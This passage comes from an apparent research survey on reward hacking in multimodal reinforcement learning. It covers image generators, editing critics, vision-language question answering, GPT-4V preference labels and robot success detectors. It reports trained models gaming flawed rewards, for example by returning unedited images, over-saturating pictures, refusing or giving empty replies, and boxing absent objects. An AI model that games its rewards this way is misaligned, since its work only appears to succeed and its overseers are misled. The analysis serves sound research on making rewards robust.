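Malformed objects are harder to classify. ORM is meant to judge only whether the picture matches the prompt, and a cow with a duplicated leg does match "a photo of a cow". Many of its 149 ties may therefore be correct for that narrow task. UnifiedReward is also supposed to measure quality, so its 92 ties look more like oversights. ORM may have misread at least one picture. For a prompt asking for a handbag to the left of a toaster, it gave the malformed picture 1.00 and the clean one 0.60, which makes sense only if the clean picture showed the arrangement less clearly.

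None of this demonstrates perceptual hallucination in the strict sense, because these reward models output a score without describing the image. ArtifactReward's result suggests that an inability to see malformations wasn't the main obstacle, since an unmodified 7-billion-parameter model found most of them when asked about them.

The word "hallucination" can also mislead here. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that a method named ConsistentRFT treats reward hacking itself as visual hallucination. In this sense, the word refers to plausible-looking generated pictures that contradict the prompt, which can occur even when the reward model reads every picture correctly.

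### Tiny differences and win rates

HPS sometimes preferred the wrong image by a very small margin. For images of a wooden table and a fabric hat, it scored the clean one 0.2878 and the malformed one 0.2893. Even a difference of 0.0015 can matter in GRPO, which magnifies it by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call the result an "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, with eight pictures per prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward model, the score kept rising while the pictures became severely over-saturated at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered, which the researchers suggest is why that run failed sooner.

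Their remedy replaces scores with comparisons. A judge compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

Here $G$ is the number of pictures in the group, and the indicator is 1 if the judge picks picture $x_i$ over $x_j$. GRPO then turns the win rates into advantages in the usual way.

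This worked well, but the explanation is incomplete. If the judge ranks eight pictures consistently, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. The best picture then gets an advantage of +1.53 even if it is only slightly better, so win rates also magnify trivial differences. They do, however, limit the influence of outliers. A picture that scores far above seven nearly equal ones gets an advantage of about +2.65 from raw scores, compared with +1.53 from win rates.

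In a control run, Wang and colleagues kept UnifiedReward as the judge but converted its scores into win rates. This greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures, so the form of the reward matters. But fidelity to the prompt, measured on their benchmark UniGenBench, rose only from 63.62 to 64.32. The full method reached 69.46 with a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think, which compares the pictures directly. Most of the gain in fidelity therefore came from the new judge.

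UniGenBench used Gemini 2.5 Pro as its grader. To check the grading, five annotators judged 400 cases. Gemini agreed with the majority in 83% of them, while agreement among the annotators was 92%. This check makes the benchmark more credible, but the annotators did not compare the trained generators.

Training with HPSv2 lowered the UniGenBench score from 61.30 to 58.77, but PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score, none of which were used in the training, all rose slightly. A held-out measure is a weak check on the reward model used in training if both favor the same kinds of images.

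Wang and colleagues also flipped 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random, and the result fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This fits the theory of random errors but does not test what happens when the judge repeats the same misreading. Comparing pairs takes longer than scoring images one at a time. Each step takes 7 seconds instead of 3 with groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 with groups of sixteen.

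### Combining several rewards

Combining several rewards so that their separate flaws might cancel out has helped only partly. An ensemble can't penalise a fault that all its members fail to detect. Adding the detector to HPS made training steadier but left the saturated colours and malformed objects. When Wang and colleagues added CLIP to HPSv2, the UniGenBench score recovered to 61.81, slightly above the untrained model's 61.30, but the pictures were still somewhat over-saturated.

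Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, offer another explanation for the failures. The best achievable score differs between prompts, but most methods push every picture towards the same high target. Once a picture is as good as its prompt allows, its score can rise further only through tricks such as extra sharpness. The loss they analyse subtracts the weighted rewards from a constant target. A constant does not affect the gradient, so the real problem is that this loss gives training no point at which to stop raising the rewards.

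Their method supplies such a point. For each prompt, the generator makes 50 pictures, and four reward models score them. The program discards a picture if another scores at least as high on all four models and higher on at least one. The remaining pictures form the Pareto frontier, a set of results the generator has already reached. Training then moves the scores of worse pictures towards the frontier. To pair these pictures with targets, it uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two distributions, which here minimizes the total squared distance between their scores.

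Of the four reward models, CLIP predicted human preferences correctly 60% of the time, HPS 73%, and ICT and HP both 88%. ICT, HP and one of the two test datasets come from earlier work by Ba and colleagues, so the two models' lead may be smaller on neutral data.

A GPT-4o agent checks sample images every 100 steps and removes any reward model that seems to be causing damage. At step 200 it found over-saturation and vertical stripes, removed HPS and returned training to step 100. At step 600 it found blurred, pixelated textures, removed CLIP and returned training to step 500. ICT and HP remained in use until the end of training. GPT-4o's judgments of whether hacking had occurred matched those of human experts in 90.5% of 200 test cases. Each check cost 1.5 cents.

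The evaluation included people. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts and considered both fidelity and appeal.

| Alternative | Share of comparisons won by the Pareto method |
|---|---|
| Untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 76% |
| Training with HP alone | 61% |
| Training with HPS alone | 74% |
| Weighted sum of all four rewards | 80% |
| Average of four separately trained models | 74% |

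The weighted sum did worst, while HP alone came closest to the full method. One good reward may therefore be better than a mixture that includes two weak ones, although the annotators didn't compare those options directly. The published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 93, so each may come from only 93 verdicts, far fewer than 300 prompts and ten annotators would suggest. Even so, the larger margins are well beyond chance.

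Ba and colleagues also counted how often a picture beat the untrained model's picture on every reward at once, which the average scores had not shown. Their method achieved this for only 17.1% of pictures, and the best alternative for 13.7%.

Voting by several judges seems to have worked better in a narrower task. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) describes training a model to write programs that draw moving objects. Several vision-language models voted on 4 to 12 specific questions about each video, and a different model graded the final tests. People agreed with the automatic verdicts 100% of the time for the original model, 88.2% after it had learned from examples and 88.7% after reinforcement learning. Agreement fell before the judges' rewards were used in training and didn't fall again afterwards, so there was no clear sign of reward hacking.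 Checking one model by hand took about 30 hours.

### Do larger judges resist hacking?

ByteDance develops the Seedream image generators and the Seedance video generators. In its *RewardDance* paper (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), it trained reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Each model compares a new image with a reference image made from the same prompt. The reference is one of the best of 16 earlier images. The reward is the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the answer to whether the new image is better than the reference.

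Human evaluators checked whether the final pictures showed the key elements of 240 prompts:

| Size of judge | Judge's accuracy on unfamiliar pairs | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

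This is good evidence that larger judges of this design train better generators. Accuracy on pairs from the judge's own training source was a poorer guide to how much the generator improved. The 4-billion-parameter judge was less accurate on those pairs than the 2-billion one (65.4% against 69.4%), but it improved Seedream far more. In video, people's net preference for the trained Seedance over the earlier version was also higher with the largest judge (49 percentage points) than with the smallest (28).

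The evidence about hacking is weaker. Wu and colleagues infer hacking from the spread of rewards late in training. With small judges the spread nearly vanished, which they interpret as a sign that the generator had settled on one kind of high-scoring picture. But the spread would also shrink if the generator had learned all it could from the judge's scores. Human scores rose even with the smallest judge, so by this measure the small judges stopped providing useful signal but did no harm. The evaluators checked only whether the pictures matched the prompt, so they could have missed a decline in appearance. Ba and colleagues tested mean reward, reward spread and KL divergence as warning signs and found none reliable.

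Switching from a scalar head to a "yes" probability made little difference. With 8-billion-parameter judges, it raised Seedream's score from 80.7 to 81.0, and adding the reference pictures raised the score to 81.6. Training the judge on written explanations added another 2 points.

A larger reward model helps less when it has not been trained for the task. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, used two general models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, as reward models for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On their test of generated pictures, the larger model's scores were closer to human scores, with an average error of 0.54 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.63 for the smaller model. Yet on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects, training with the smaller model raised the generator's score from 0.52 to 0.76, while training with the larger one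 raised it only to 0.70. Results on other benchmarks were mixed.

### Critics for image editing

In image editing, a judge has to compare two pictures and check both execution (whether the requested change happened) and consistency (whether everything else stayed the same). General models are poor at judging consistency. Zhao and colleagues had human experts score edits from 1 to 5 on each criterion. Qwen3-VL-8B's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.66 points for execution and 1.12 for consistency. GPT-4o did about as badly, at 0.73 and 1.16, while Gemini 3 Pro was off by only 0.54 and 0.57.

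The researchers noticed that models could often describe differences between two pictures that they had missed when scoring the edit. So, to build training data for their own critic, they had a model list all the differences first and gave the list to the model that scored the edit. The resulting critic, FIRM-Edit-8B, was trained on 370,000 examples and cut the errors to 0.53 and 0.73.

They then trained an editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, with each critic for 150 steps and tested it on GEdit-Bench, which scores edits out of 10:

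| Critic used as reward | Following the instruction | Picture quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.04 | 8.22 | 7.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.94 | 8.16 | 7.65 |
| FIRM-Edit-8B | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 |

With the general models as critics, the editor's overall score rose because its pictures looked better, even though it followed instructions slightly less well. Only the specialised critic improved both appearance and instruction following. The differences are small enough that chance could account for some of them, and Zhao and colleagues report no human comparison of the trained editors.

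The researchers attribute the general critics' errors largely to hallucination. For editing, their evidence is that these critics gave higher rewards throughout training, as a critic would if it overlooked small unwanted changes. For image generation, the general critics gave lower rewards than the specialised one, and the researchers again blame hallucination. But a critic can be stricter or more lenient without misreading anything, so the level of its rewards doesn't show whether it hallucinated.

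The worst failure in this study came from a formula. At first, the reward was the average of execution and consistency. The editor discovered that it could return the original picture unchanged, and its overall score fell from 7.54 to 1.06. FIRM-Edit-8B had judged these pictures correctly, because an unchanged picture really is perfectly consistent. On a scale from 0 to 1, doing nothing earned 0 for execution and 1 for consistency, an average of 0.5. An edit that was half right on both counts earned the same. The revised reward is

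$$R = \text{execution}\times(0.6 + 0.4\times\text{consistency}),$$

which gives 0 for doing nothing and 0.4 for the half-right edit. With this formula and the same critic, the editor reached 7.84.

Something similar happened in image generation when the only reward was for following the prompt. When a short prompt just named an object, the generator drew a black silhouette of it. The silhouette matched the prompt, so this was another gap in what the reward measured. Multiplying the reward by a term for picture quality reduced the problem.

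Long, Yang and colleagues (2026) deal with perception in image editing more directly in *SpatialReward*. They found that critics often ignore the original picture and judge only the edited one. One critic, for example, missed that a doctor's mask had disappeared and that the patient's pose had changed. SpatialReward draws boxes around the edited regions, refers to those boxes as it compares the pictures, and then gives its scores. It judges naturalness and visual flaws separately, without seeing the original. As a reward for the editor OmniGen2, it raised the GEdit-Bench score by 0.90, twice the gain of 0.45 with GPT-4.1. Some of that gain may come from the critic's training on 260,000 examples annotated by stronger models, rather than from the boxes.

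In *Evaluation-Verification Reward for Consistent Multi-Reference Image Editing*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied edits that place an object from one picture into a scene from another. They report that critics that reason at length come to rely on their own text instead of the pictures, and that judging several qualities at once can push the scores towards perfect. Their critic therefore judges each of five qualities separately and writes several short assessments of each. A verifier, which can be the same model, then compares every assessment with the pictures and discards those the pictures don't support.

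Suppose three assessments of the object's likeness give scores of 5, 5 and 2, and the two favourable ones mention a logo that isn't there. The average of all three is 4, but verification rejects the two favourable ones, which leaves a score of 2. The final reward is the geometric mean of the scores for the five qualities, so one very low score lowers it sharply. Under the published formula, if the verifier rejects every assessment of a quality, that quality scores 0 and the final reward is also 0, however good the picture is.

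People preferred the trained editor to the original Qwen-Image-Edit in 67% of comparisons. This is one of the few human evaluations involving a critic designed to prevent hallucination, but it measures the whole training process and doesn't show how much the verifier contributed. A verifier built from the same model may also accept a false statement if it misreads the picture in the same way.

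## Training runs in models that answer questions about images

Most automatic rewards for answers about images check only the text, so a policy can raise its score without describing the image better. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on such rewards and measured how often the answers got worse.

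In their main task, the policy receives a picture with a question and should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Each model first learned from 2,439 example answers, and this version is the baseline. GRPO then continued the training on 649 questions, 36% of them risky. The test set has 320 questions.

### Three rewards for the same task

The first reward, R1, checks only the form of the answer. It looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and adds small terms for length and repetition. It receives each question's risk label but not the picture or a reference answer. On a risky question, a refusal scores +3 and an answer scores −3. On a harmless question, an answer scores +1.5 and a refusal scores −1.5.

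These numbers favour refusal when the policy is unsure. If it gives a question probability $p$ of being risky, refusing has an expected reward of

$$3p - 1.5(1-p) = 4.5p - 1.5,$$

and answering has the same amount with the opposite sign. Refusing is therefore better whenever $p$ exceeds one third. Because 36% of the training questions are risky, a policy that ignored both picture and question would do slightly better by refusing everything than by answering everything. A policy that could tell the two kinds apart would do far better than either, averaging about 2 points, so R1 does not make blanket refusal the best strategy.

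R1 does not score an answer's content, which is its larger gap. It also deducts 0.01 per word, so on a harmless question a helpful 100-word answer scores about 0.6, while a seven-word reply with no useful content scores about 1.5.

R2 adds a comparison with a reference answer written by a larger model. An answer that contains a share $c$ of the reference's words earns $3\sqrt{c}$ points, so a quarter of the words earns 1.5 points and all of them earn 3. R2 also gives less weight to the decision to refuse.

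R3 adds visual evidence in the form of a list of about 19 visible things, which a vision-language model made for each picture before training. R3 gives credit for words on this list and deducts points for words that appear in neither the list nor the reference. The check only compares words, so "the dog is chasing the cat" and "the cat is chasing the dog" get the same credit. If the vision-language model listed an object that wasn't there, R3 would reward the policy for mentioning it. Yao and colleagues don't measure how often the lists were wrong.

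### Two rates of hacking

Another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, graded the final answers. It saw the picture, the question, the risk label and a reference answer, and decided whether each answer was "hacking". Its instructions cover generic replies, needless refusals and answers that are safe but unhelpful. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of the trained policy's answers that receive this label. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share among answers that the training reward scored above the baseline's answer to the same question:

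$$\mathrm{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{trained}}) > r(y_{\text{baseline}})\big)$$

Suppose the grader labels 30 of 100 answers as hacking, which gives an RHR of 30%. The reward rose on 40 of the questions, and 18 of those 40 answers are hacking, so the NRFR is 45%. If higher rewards were unrelated to hacking, about 30% of those 40 answers, or 12, would be hacking. The higher count of 18 suggests that the reward reinforced hacking, and that training therefore produced some of these failures.

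But the NRFR doesn't account for whether the baseline had already failed. If the baseline also refused 10 of those 18 questions, in longer sentences, the reward may have risen on those 10 only because the refusals got shorter. Training would then have created at most 8 failures. Yao and colleagues found that the NRFR exceeded the RHR for the smallest and largest models under both R1 and R2, though the gap was narrower under R2. This is good evidence that the reward was misdirected, but it doesn't show how many failures training created.

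The grader also scored the baseline's and the trained policy's answers from 0 to 10. The worse rate is the share of questions on which the trained policy scored lower than the baseline.

### Model size and better rewards

| Model size | RHR with R1 | RHR with R2 | RHR with R3 | Worse rate with R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 35.3% |
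| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 26.4% |

Under R1, the hacking rate fell from 42.6% to 18.3% as the models grew. Yet 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were worse than before, and its average score dropped by 0.64 points. Many answers may have become less detailed without becoming bad enough to count as hacking, which would explain both results. R1's deduction for each word would encourage this.

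R2 raised the average score at every size, though only by 0.01 to 0.48 points. Part of its advantage over R1 may come from the grading method, because R2 trains the policy to resemble a reference answer and the grader also compares answers with a reference.

The worse rates should be treated with caution as absolute figures, because they count even a small drop in score and the grader's prompt shows which answer comes from the baseline and which from the trained model. Comparisons between rewards are more reliable, since the same grader scored every policy.

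When Yao and colleagues added questions of unclear risk, the smallest model's hacking rate under R1 rose to 48.1%. On these questions R1 gives 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering, while the reference response answers the question and adds a safety note. The reward and the grader therefore apply different standards to these questions, so a policy that follows the reward perfectly will score badly with the grader.

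A separate stress test compared training algorithms. The reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for a near miss and −1 for anything else, whatever the question. GRPO's hacking rate was 48 to 53% across three model sizes, compared with 67 to 68% for RLOO, a method that subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. This is consistent with how the two methods score an answer. When one answer in a group of eight is the exact refusal and the rest get −1, its advantage is 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. GRPO may therefore be safer against large reward errors, but unlike RLOO, it magnifies tiny ones such as the HPS margins in image generation.

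### Keywords against a vision-language judge

Adding R3's keyword check to R2 raised the smallest model's hacking rate from 25.5% to 27.7%. For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the keyword check with a vision-language judge that decided whether the answer was based on the image. On those questions, adding the judge's check lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it.

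Safety decisions and chart questions differ in many ways besides the verifier. The two checks also work differently, since the keyword version deducts points for unlisted words even if they are true. The changes are also small. The 2.2-point increase is about 7 of 320 answers, well within sampling error, though it is somewhat more credible because R3 does worse than R2 at all four sizes in the table. Yao and colleagues don't give the number of chart questions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 1.5-point improvement could be due to chance.

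The choice of grader is a more serious problem. Yao and colleagues say in their description of the rewards that Qwen3-VL-235B judged the chart answers during training, but they say in their description of the grading that it never took part in training. If the first account is right, the same model supplied the reward and graded the final answers. Suppose a bar in a chart stands at 40, the policy says 45, and the judge misreads the bar and accepts the answer. Training reinforces the answer, and the final grader probably accepts it too. The measured hacking rate could then fall while the true rate rose. The two prompts differ, so the model may not repeat every mistake. A convincing test would run both checks on the same questions and have people or an unrelated model grade the results.

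Nearly all the other rewards in the study are fixed rules that reward refusal phrases, matching words or correct formatting. A policy can exploit these rules without any model misreading a picture. The grader's instructions don't mention false statements about the picture, so the grader could fail to label a fluent answer with invented details as hacking. The study therefore gives good evidence about crude rewards but very little about hallucinating judges. Yang and colleagues used a learned multimodal reward model in GRPO and found training unstable when the model scored answers one at a time instead of together, but instability can have many causes besides misread pictures.

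### Preference labels from a model that misreads

A judge's visual errors can also enter training through a fixed dataset. In *VLFeedback*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) collected 82,400 instructions, mostly about images, and had at least four models from a pool of 12 respond to each. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the picture and ethics. In each pair, the answer with the higher average became the preferred one. This cost about $0.004 per instruction.

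One question was whether there was an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. There was, but GPT-4V, the labeller, missed it. For faithfulness, it gave a 5 to an answer that denied the clock was there and a 1 to an answer that described it correctly. Both answers received 5 on the other two criteria, so the false one won with an average score of 5.0 to 3.7. All the human annotators who checked the pair disagreed with GPT-4V. Its hallucination, a confident statement that the clock was absent, became a training target.

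The policy learns from such pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the score replaced by $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy has made an answer. For the clock pair, the policy lowers its loss by making the denial more probable relative to the true answer, because DPO treats a wrong label like a right one. Although the policy can inherit the judge's errors, it can't search for others as it can under GRPO, because the labels are fixed and its own answers get no new scores.

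It is unclear how common such labels are. GPT-4V agreed with people on 76% of 200 pairs, exactly as often as people agreed with one another. Some disagreements reflect taste and others misreadings, but the agreement rate doesn't show how many are of each kind. Because the text alone is almost enough to predict VLFeedback's preferences, much of what a policy learns from the labels probably has little to do with vision.

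On average, the labels still helped the models that Li and colleagues trained. On MMHal-Bench, which tests whether models make false statements about images, Qwen-VL-Chat's score rose from 2.89 to 3.02, and two versions of LLaVA-Next each gained about 0.3. The test has only 96 questions, so Qwen-VL-Chat's gain could be due to chance. A smaller comparison used 1,400 pairs each from RLHF-V and VLFeedback. Training on RLHF-V's human-corrected answers improved the MMHal-Bench score, while training on VLFeedback's pairs left it roughly unchanged but gave better results on a test of general perception. The two sources differ in their questions and answers as well as their labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-4V's mistakes.

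### Changing only the labels

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) trained three models on VLFeedback's answers and changed only the rule for choosing the preferred answer. The first rule used GPT-4V's ratings, and the second used CLIP similarity. The third, their own, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features respond to both pictures of a thing, such as a zebra, and words for it. An answer's grounding score is the不 share of its active features of this kind that the picture also activates. If the answer activates 50 of these features and the picture activates 40 of the same ones, the score is 0.8.

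This table shows the share of answers on Object HalBench that mentioned at least one object absent from the image. The test checks descriptions against known objects without an AI judge.

| Rule for choosing the preferred answer | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 52.7% | 50.7% | 27.0% |
| GPT-4V's ratings | 43.7% | 41.3% | 30.3% |
| CLIP similarity | 42.3% | 45.7% | 26.7% |
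| Grounding score | 18.7% | 26.7% | 21.0% |

GPT-4V's labels reduced invented objects in the two LLaVA models but increased them by 3.3 points in InternVL3, which made far fewer such errors to begin with. Flawed labels could plausibly help a weak model and harm a better one. The increase is small, but InternVL3's rate also rose, from 34.4% to 38.0%, on a second test that used photographs from the COCO dataset.

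GPT-4V may not be the only cause of the increase. CLIP similarity and two other rules also raised InternVL3's rate on the COCO test, so learning from answers that mostly came from older models could itself be harmful. Liang and colleagues partly addressed this by having each model generate its own candidate answers. Labels from an AI judge still brought no improvement for InternVL3 on these two tests (29.3% and 37.4%), while the grounding score reduced the rates to 19.3% and 27.4%.

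But these experiments don't show that the judge's visual errors caused the difference. GPT-4V also rated helpfulness and ethics, so it could prefer an answer with an invented object even after noticing the error. Some of the reduction in errors also came from saying less. With the original VLFeedback answers, the grounding score lowered the share of objects in the images that LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned from 51.8% to 48.0%, while GPT-4V's labels raised it to 54.3%. This trade-off disappeared when the models generated their own answers.

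The evidence that trained models inherit style is stronger. Liang and colleagues added cautious phrases to 96 answers, changing "there is" to "there appears to be", for example. They also added an opening phrase and a filler sentence, but didn't add or remove any objects. Three current judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the edited answers 0.17 to 0.20 higher on average than the originals. In VLFeedback, preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many cautious phrases as rejected answers of similar length. After DPO on such pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B used 2.3 times as many cautious phrases as before. Longer answers might account for part of that increase, because the counts aren't adjusted for length.

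When an image contains no dog, a judge has some reason to penalize "there appears to be a dog" less than "there is a dog." But training on this preference teaches the policy to sound less certain instead of recognizing objects more accurately.

### What wrong visual labels do

The missing experiment would identify the pairs that a labeller misread, correct them and train again. Qi and Wang (2026) did something similar in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, although their wrong labels came from existing annotations of photographs rather than a judge. They generated pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a car is above or below a skateboard, collected those that Qwen3-VL-8B seemed to get wrong, and trained the model on the stored answers.

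A human audit of 100 apparent failures found 45 real errors by the model, 37 wrong labels and 18 unclear cases. Wrong labels are this common because they make correct answers look like failures, so a search for failures also collects them. The same would happen if a developer used a judge to find a policy's mistakes and trained only on those.

Qi and Wang filtered the labels by having three vision-language models answer each question from the picture without seeing the stored answer. They kept a pair only if the majority agreed with both of its labels. They then compared the trained models on pairs that a person had labelled independently.

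| Training | Pairs correct | Negations about absent objects correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Unfiltered labels | 80.8% | 4.0% |
| Filtered labels | 92.4% | 65.9% |

The second column covers questions such as "Is there no toaster in the image?" when the picture contains no toaster. The model trained on unfiltered labels got almost all of these wrong, much worse than guessing, so it had learned a consistent wrong rule. This did not show up in any of the benchmarks Qi and Wang used during development.

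The experiment shows that false labels about pictures can damage a model that began with good perception, and that a panel of vision-language models can improve labels if its members agree and don't see the proposed answer first. In the audited sample, the panel rejected 36 of the 37 wrong labels but also discarded a third of the model's real errors. Qi and Wang had used that sample to calibrate the panel, so it may perform worse on new data.

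Bad labels don't explain all the harm, since even the filtered version got worse at negations about absent objects, which were rare in its training data. The training was also supervised, so the model had a correct answer to imitate for each question. DPO on mislabelled pairs should do harm too, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

### A hacked reward without a judge

A policy can also learn to report absent objects when no reward model has misread the image. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to find objects and draw boxes around them. A program compared the boxes with human annotations and calculated the reward as mean average precision (mAP), a standard detection measure that averages over object categories.

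The program skipped any category that had no annotated object in the picture. The prompts always included one to three descriptions of absent objects, so the policy could draw boxes for those without a penalty. It learned to report nearly everything the prompt listed, and its answers grew longer. On a COCO test that asked about all 80 categories and penalized false boxes, its mAP fell from 14.2 before training to 11.8 after.

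Shen and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty for extra boxes:

$$R = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\text{number of annotated objects}}{\text{number of predicted boxes}}\right)\times \mathrm{mAP}$$

Suppose a picture contains two dogs, and the policy boxes both correctly but adds six boxes for absent cats and bicycles. The plain reward is still 1, because only the dogs count. The penalty lowers it to 2/8, or 0.25. Training with the penalty raised the test score to 21.1, and the policy began to reason about which objects were present before drawing any boxes.

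The plain reward had led the policy to invent objects even though people had supplied the reference boxes and the reward program did not use the image. An increase in false statements after training therefore does not by itself show that a judge hallucinated. Researchers also have to check how the reward scored those statements, and whether a misread image or a gap in the formula caused those scores.

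## Training runs with simulated agents whose true success is known

In image generation and question answering, most researchers graded the trained policy with another model, which could share the reward model's mistakes. A simulator avoids this problem because it tracks the position of every object, so a short program can check whether an agent completed its task without using images. The reward model receives only rendered images. Researchers can plot its reward and the true success rate on the same graph, where reward hacking appears as a widening gap between the two.

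Researchers can also repeat the run using the simulator's measure of success as the reward. They need this control because training can go wrong for reasons unrelated to the reward model. In some of the robot tasks below, true success slipped after its peak even when every reward was correct.

### A rising reward with no success

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, a task called Assemble-Nut. At every time step, their success detector, Qwen3-VL-8B, received frames from the attempt so far and answered 1 or 0. The reward rose during training, but the arm did not complete the task in any of five runs.

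The judge often reported success too early, for example when the gripper had only picked up the nut. In clips from expert demonstrations, it accepted 5.3% of those in which the task was unfinished and 0.6% of those in which it was finished. Rad and colleagues call the second rate minus the first $J$, which here was about −4.7 percentage points. Their theory predicts that failures will take over when $J$ is negative, though it covers only random errors, and these were not random.

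Asking for a verdict at every step probably made the problem worse, since an arm that holds a pose the model mistakes for success can collect a reward repeatedly. In their main experiments, Gumbsch and colleagues asked for one verdict at the end of each attempt, which also takes far less compute.

### Rewriting the instruction

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge's weights alone and rewrites its instruction before training begins. It needs 3 to 10 demonstrations with a label at each step for whether the task is complete. A demonstration of $T$ steps yields $T$ clips, each starting at the beginning and ending one step later than the last. A second vision-language model then receives the current instruction, a labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong. It writes a new instruction, and the program tests the judge with it on all the clips.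 The new instruction replaces the old one if it scores higher on

$$\hat{O}(p) = \mathrm{TNR}(p) + 0.01\,\mathrm{TPR}(p),$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects with instruction $p$, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The search repeats this step 100 times.

With this small weight, one percentage point of false positives lowers the score as much as rejecting every success. An instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The original instruction for PickPlace-Can, in which a robot puts a can in the right container, accepted every success and 26.1% of failures, so it scored only 0.749. Once a search finds an instruction that rejects everything, it rarely finds a better one, because only an instruction with a false positive rate below 1% can score higher. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran ten searches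 for each task, using two sizes of rewriting model, and kept the best result.

| Task | Finished clips accepted, before and after | Unfinished clips accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Assemble-Nut | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Stick-Pull | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| PickPlace-Can | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| NutAssembly-Square | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

The zeros in the last column are too favorable because they come from the same three demonstrations that guided the search. All three show an expert progressing toward success, with none of the dropped nuts or overturned boxes that a policy often produces during training.

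The new instructions nevertheless improved the policies. Gumbsch and colleagues report success only as learning curves. On four tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, policies trained on the true reward peaked at about 60 to 80% success. Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40% over other judges and came close to the true reward on Coffee-Push, in which a robot pushes a mug under a coffee machine. The original instruction led to some success on a few of these tasks, while the judge from *RoboReward* (2026), a model trained on robot videos, led to no consistent success. Demo2Reward also did better than the original instruction on PickPlace-Can, on NutAssembly-Square, and on a physical robot putting a lid on a pot.

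In the last two rows of the table, $J$ fell from 73.9 to 68.8 points on PickPlace-Can and from 31.9 to 6.7 on NutAssembly-Square, yet both policies learned better. If the errors had been random, both should have learned more slowly. This suggests that the false positives did far more harm than their measured rates implied. A false-positive rate of 1.4% on expert clips could easily be much higher on a policy's own attempts.

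The rewritten instructions don't correct the judge's perception. The one for Stick-Pull refers to a red stick, although the stick is blue. One instruction for Box-Close, in which the robot must close a box with its cover, requires the robot to lift the box and never mentions the cover. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such wording fits how the judge represents the scene. Three different instructions for Box-Close led to similar success rates, so odd wording can work. But an instruction fitted to a misreading may fail if the camera or lighting changes, a kind of overfitting that Gumbsch and colleagues warn about.

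They also tried more obvious improvements to the judge on two tasks. A larger model with 32 billion parameters brought no substantial gain and sometimes did worse. Having the judge reason in writing, showing it the full video and adding a demonstration to the prompt all led to worse policies.

### Rewards for falling off a cliff

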